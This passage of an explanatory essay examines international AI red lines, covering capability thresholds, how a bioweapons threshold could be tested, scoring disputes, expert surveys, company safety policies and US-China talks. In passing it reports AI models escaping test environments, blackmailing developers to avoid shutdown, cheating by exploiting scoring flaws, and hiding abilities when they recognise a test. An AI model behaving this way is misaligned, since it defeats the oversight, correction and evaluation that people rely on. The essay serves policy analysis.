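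The leading country might also refuse the bargain. Sharing warnings makes sense if both countries expect to keep competing and neither expects a small lead to last. But if the leading country thinks a short lead in AI could bring permanent dominance, sharing warnings would mean giving away its main advantage, and only the country behind would be eager to sign.

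## Capability thresholds and AI red lines

A capability threshold is defined by what an AI system can do, as shown by tests. Unlike a compute limit, it doesn't loosen as algorithms improve. A model that can design a dangerous virus crosses a threshold for that ability whether it took 10^22 or 10^27 FLOP to train. But a model's abilities are much harder to measure than the size of its training run. And nobody can test a model before it exists, so most proposals keep compute as an early filter.

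### Capability, behaviour and use

Lists of AI red lines usually mix capability thresholds with limits on behaviour, which forbid a system from doing certain things, and limits on use, which forbid people from using a system for certain purposes. A model that could explain how to make sarin but refuses to do so has crossed a capability threshold for chemical weapons without breaking a limit on behaviour. If someone tricks it into answering, the model breaks the limit on behaviour and the person breaks the limit on use.

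Whom a treaty has to monitor depends on whether it limits how AI systems behave or how people use them. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, compares limits on behaviour to the safeguards that prevent plane crashes and reactor meltdowns. Under these limits, the developer has to show in advance that the system will comply. Limits on use bind whoever runs the system, and authorities mostly enforce them afterwards. Several governments already have limits on use. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans public social scoring and some kinds of real-time facial recognition.

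A model's capabilities matter most once its developer has lost control of it. Anyone who steals the weights, or downloads them legally, can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, after which limits on its behaviour offer no protection.

### The lines on offer

In March 2024 Western and Chinese scientists agreed on five red lines at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out each in a sentence or two. The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed on 22 September 2025. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, and more than 50 organisations signed it, asking governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The call names no red lines, but its organisers published eight examples separately.

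The table sorts most of the lines in both lists by what they limit and whether anyone could measure a breach.

| Line | List | Type | Could anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying itself without human approval | Both | Capability | Largely. Copying is a distinct event that testers can watch for on a sealed computer |
| Improving itself without human approval | Both | Capability | Partly. Developers already use AI to improve AI, so drafters must say how much is too much |
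| Increasing its own power "unduly" | Beijing | Behaviour | Hardly, until someone defines "unduly" |
| Helping to build weapons of mass destruction | Both | Capability | Yes, once drafters choose a task, a comparison and a level |
| Carrying out cyberattacks that cause serious losses | Beijing | Capability | Partly. Testers can stage attacks on copies of real systems but must guess at the losses |
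| Consistently misleading its designers or regulators | Beijing | Capability | Hardly. The better the deception, the less a test reveals |
| Passing as human without saying so | Global Call | Behaviour | Largely. Testers can talk to the system |
| Being impossible to shut down | Global Call | Behaviour | Partly. Drills can test a shutdown, but not of copies that have escaped |
| Deciding on a nuclear launch | Global Call | Use | In principle, but states keep the evidence secret |
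| Killing people without meaningful human control | Global Call | Use | Hardly. Approving a target without thinking looks much like deciding |

The OECD article similarly regards copying as easier to define than power-seeking, because copying involves identifiable actions. It suggests defining power-seeking as any action that gives the system a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This definition mostly replaces "unduly" with "substantially", and a model that rented a second server for a legitimate task might break the rule. The article is more useful for its method than for this example. Drafters would mark some conduct as clearly acceptable and some as clearly unacceptable, then use individual cases to narrow the gap.

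Red lines can also be defined by incidents. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said that an AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. Such incidents are easy to recognise, but Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, points out that both had already happened in some form. In July one of OpenAI's models had broken out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and several laboratories had seen blackmail in their own tests. Neither triggered an international response, because no agreement specified what should follow.

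IDAIS would put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems won't cross a red line. The OECD article admits that developers of today's language models probably couldn't meet this requirement, because nobody understands the models well enough and users keep finding prompts that defeat their safeguards. Ordinary testing doesn't help much. If a tester makes 1,000 random requests and sees no violation, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or 300,000 violations in a hundred million requests. People looking for a weakness would find violations at a higher rate, because they don't choose their requests at random.

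According to the article, developers who can't prove compliance must redesign their systems. A government whose largest companies sell those systems would have a strong reason to reject this requirement. To discourage refusal, IDAIS proposes that countries get access to global markets only if an international audit finds that their rules meet the common standard. The Montreal Protocol put similar pressure on countries that didn't join.

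### Leaving the exact lines for later

The organisers of the Global Call deliberately left specific lines out of the text. One of them said that the exact wording is delicate and should come from a dedicated negotiation. Even the core team was unsure how to word the lines, and this organiser thought some versions would do more harm than good. Many signatories would probably not have signed a text that included a specific line. The organiser expects a treaty to state each red line in general terms, and a technical body to turn it into a test and update that test as the science changes.

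Critics reply that calling for red lines without specifying them differs little from calling for good regulation. Most of the published examples have no clear point at which a breach begins. One critic showed that the same wording could easily be used to ban AI systems that threaten jobs or use scarce water, bans that many signatories would oppose. The critic also expects trouble when signatories discover that they agreed to different things.

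The organiser answered that a threshold can be useful even if it is arbitrary. Regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft set a maximum yearly chance of catastrophe, and having a limit matters more than whether it is one in 10,000 or one in 100,000.

The petition could reasonably be vague, since it binds nobody and was meant to get governments talking. Vagueness is a worse choice for a treaty, as Iran and the United States found when they signed a memorandum that each read differently. The Chemical Weapons Convention supports the organiser's plan, because it combines a general ban with technical lists that members can update, but its drafters had finished the first lists before anyone signed. Governments that adopted AI red lines and left all the tests to a later body would be agreeing to limits without knowing how strict they would be.

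### Writing one line as a test

The Beijing statement would forbid AI systems that "substantially increase" people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. To make this testable for biological weapons, drafters have to specify the task, the people being helped, the baseline for comparison and how large an improvement counts.

In one possible test of whether an AI model crosses a red line (the numbers are invented), science graduates without laboratory training would have eight weeks to produce a harmless stand-in for a dangerous microbe. One group would use the model with its refusals removed, and the other would use only textbooks and the internet as it was in 2023. The model would cross the line if the first group's success rate was at least 10 percentage points higher than the second group's.

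| Choice | Strict version | Middle version | Loose version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer written questions about laboratory methods | Produce a harmless stand-in | Complete every step to a working weapon |
| Who is helped | Anyone, including experts | Science graduates without laboratory training | People with no scientific education |
| Compared with | No help at all | Textbooks and the internet of 2023 | The best AI model already available |
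| Level that counts | Any improvement | 10 percentage points | Nearly everyone succeeds |

A strict red line that prohibited any system able to answer textbook questions would cover almost every capable model, and probably good search engines too. Vaccine researchers would lose a useful tool, and governments would have little reason to sign. Those that did sign would be under pressure to cheat or reinterpret the test, because few people believe that answering such questions is the same as building a weapon.

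The loose version would attract more signatures but warn too late. If a model can help people with no scientific education complete every step, an earlier model could have helped trained people do the same. The loose version would also miss a model that solved the one problem holding back a skilled group, because the test includes no skilled people.

If the loose comparison only requires each new model to be at most slightly better than the last, a series of small improvements can lead to a weapon without any model crossing the line. Iran shortened its breakout time through similar small steps. A fixed baseline, such as the internet of 2023, prevents this, although testers would find it harder to recreate each year.

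Even the middle version needs many volunteers. Suppose that 10% succeed without the model and 20% with it, which puts the model exactly at the line. With 50 people in each group, there is about a one in ten chance that the group using the model does no better than the other. Testers would need about 400 in each group to reduce the uncertainty to 5 percentage points either way, and the developer might have a newer model by the time they finished.

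### Why one model gets several scores

A test of this kind shows the minimum a model can do, because someone else may get more out of it with better instructions, more time, a search tool or a hundred attempts instead of one. A model that succeeds therefore has the ability, but one that fails may have it too. By contrast, the energy an explosion releases doesn't depend on the skill of the seismologist measuring it.

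GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how much a model's test score can depend on the software used to run the test. On the day of its release, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without training. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. It scored 99.9% with a harness that included tools OpenAI designed to help the model manage its working notes. A legal cap set between the two scores would have allowed or banned the model depending on which harness was used.

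The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models fairly, because every model is tested with the same harness. A treaty needs the higher figure, because someone planning an attack would use the best tools available. Inspectors would then depend on developers to provide or at least reveal those tools, and a developer close to a cap would have a strong incentive to withhold the best ones.

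Scoring rules can matter even more. METR, an American research group that tests AI systems, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. In June 2026 METR published three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ in how METR scored runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. The figure is lower when cheating runs get less credit. METR does not regard the results as robust and considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

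The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, whereas American officials in the 1970s accepted that their estimates of Soviet test yields might be wrong by a factor of two. Under a cap of 40 hours, a normal working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass on one scoring rule and fail on the other two. Negotiators could settle this with a counting rule like the one in New START, which counted every bomber as one warhead. But counting cheating as failure gives a developer whose model cheats often a lower score and more room under the cap, while counting it as success may ban a model for something it can't do.

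Models may also recognise that they are in a test and behave differently. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told delegates in July 2026 that tests had shown frontier models doing this, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*. If a model hides an ability, the test misses a violation, and repeating the test won't correct the error because it is in the same direction each time. Tests can also falsely indicate a violation, since a model trained on the test questions can get a high score without having the skill.

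Drafters can allow for capabilities that tests miss by setting a stricter threshold, well below the level that worries them. But they can't say how much stricter it needs to be without knowing how much the tests miss.

### What experts want from thresholds

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a project of researchers in Oxford and at the OECD, is the largest study of expert opinion on these questions. The researchers invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, about 70% from the OECD's network and the rest AI researchers from outside it, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A public consultation with open questions drew 45 participants, at least three of whom had also taken the survey.

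The survey's definitions differ slightly from ordinary usage. A capability threshold depends on both what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate, while a red line is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Under these definitions, a capability threshold works like a trigger and a red line like a cap.

| Statement | Training compute | Capability thresholds | Red lines |
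|---|---|---|---|
| There should be thresholds of this kind | 0.28 | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| They should help decide whether to pause development | Not asked | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| A company that crosses one should tell an independent public body | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| A company that crosses one should pause | Not asked | 0.83, if it lacks adequate safeguards | 1.27 |

The experts surveyed disagreed most about compute thresholds. They mostly agreed that compute alone should not decide whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20), but gave weaker support to using it to choose which systems to examine (0.68 overall). Participants from companies leaned slightly against this second use (−0.17), while the others leaned in favour (0.79). The companies' answers may partly reflect the extra work a compute trigger brings them.

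The statement with the most support was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), but the experts also agreed that the limitations of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate (1.21). They still preferred capability thresholds, and were lukewarm about thresholds that are easy to count. There was only a moderate majority view on whether thresholds should be numerical (0.62), and about a third of the experts were neutral.

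Schuett and colleagues warn that they never asked experts whether thresholds are a good idea, and that asking so much about their design may have suggested that they are. Most questions were also about companies and regulators. An expert who wants a company to pause after crossing a red line does not necessarily want the United States to pause if China might not. The experts did favour international harmonisation (1.14), but they answered before the test results and incidents of 2026.

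Experts discussed specific red lines in more detail in London on 4 December 2025, at a meeting held as part of the annual Athens Roundtable conference. The 76 participants came from 16 countries and included staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises the discussion. The organisation was not a neutral host, because it had helped to launch the Global Call, but it stresses that the red lines it lists had notable support but not full consensus.

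The participants proposed studying manipulation by comparing people alone, people with AI, and AI alone. A red line on manipulation would depend on how far a system can change people's beliefs. Some objected that psychological harm is often delayed and differs from person to person, so insisting on numbers could mean that nobody ever acts.

The participants turned a vague fear of losing control of AI into limits that an inspector could check. One would ban models that update their own weights while running. Another would deny advanced models direct access to the computers they run on and to large financial or cloud services. An inspector can examine how a company has connected a system without judging the system's intentions. The participants recognised that a capable model might still get around these limits by finding a security flaw or persuading a person to act for it.

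They had less success with self-improvement. AI already contributes to AI research, and contributes a little more each year, so they thought any limit would be arbitrary and therefore open to political and technical dispute. They left the capability levels that should trigger restrictions "yet to be defined".

For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, several participants preferred asking courts to apply existing treaties to AI rather than negotiating a new one. This would save years, but the Biological Weapons Convention defines its ban by purpose and sets no numerical limit. A court could therefore confirm that helping to build a weapon is illegal without deciding how much help a model is allowed to be capable of giving.

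### When a company's own line binds

AI companies have also published their own capability thresholds, and some have been tested in practice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for what a model could do. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that drops the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and nobody is safer.

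OpenAI reached one of its own thresholds and, by its own reading, kept the commitment attached to it. Under its framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems. OpenAI had said that it would halt development at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra was Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. It confirmed the designation on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later.

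OpenAI responded to the danger by limiting the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced requests. In the survey's terms, this was a capability threshold rather than a red line, because good enough safeguards made the capability acceptable. OpenAI itself chose the threshold, ran the tests and judged the safeguards. The surveyed experts disagreed most strongly with the statement that companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43).

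Participants in the Athens Roundtable recommended that regulators measure how well companies follow their own published policies. Less than three months later, Anthropic loosened a limit in its policy, but a regulator following that advice would have found the company compliant both before and after the change.

Companies' voluntary policies are weak evidence of how governments would behave under a treaty. A company that pauses alone gives something up without getting restraint from its rivals in return, which is the main thing a treaty offers. It can also rewrite its policy without anyone's consent, and it faces no inspectors or agreed penalty. These differences also make a company's compliance hard to interpret. OpenAI's threshold didn't stop Astra's release, so it doesn't show that companies would comply with a threshold that did block a release.

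One part of the experience probably carries over to treaties. Anthropic's argument resembles the American complaint that the INF Treaty did not bind China. A treaty that leaves out a serious competitor would put its members in Anthropic's position.

### Where diplomacy stands

No government had agreed to a measurable capability threshold by late November 2026. The United States and China came closest to a common process in September, when they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, instead of "AI".

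On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In the Chinese account, reproduced in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control.

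The agreement Bessent described is a red line that limits use but not capability. Neither country has to give up or even test a model. Compliance would also be hard to check. The experts in London had warned that an outsider can't easily tell whether a human is making a decision or merely approving what a machine recommends, and Bessent did not explain which operations are "major".

In the United States, the White House has preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls, external auditors and board oversight. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves, and no court can enforce it.

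António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, argued in September that voluntary pauses won't solve the problem if they are isolated and nobody can verify them (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). On 24 November he asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate and verify its risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Such baselines and methods are close to what a capability threshold requires. But Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)). He repeated the point in Shenzhen, a day after Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, called the lack of global governance an enormous risk (Daily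 Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*).

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is unlikely to meet the Global Call's deadline of the end of 2026. tportal's *Glavni tajnik UN-a* explains that its first meeting, in Geneva in July, was for discussing rules, not concluding an agreement. The next meeting is due in May 2027. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

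Exchanging testing methods may be the most useful item on the American and Chinese agenda. American and Chinese testers could begin with a joint experiment, as American and Soviet scientists did when they measured each other's explosions in 1988. They could run the same tests on a model that anyone can download and find out why their scores differ. Neither country would have to reveal its best model. Tests for weapons skills would be the hardest to share, because a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon also reveals what the test's designers know about building one.
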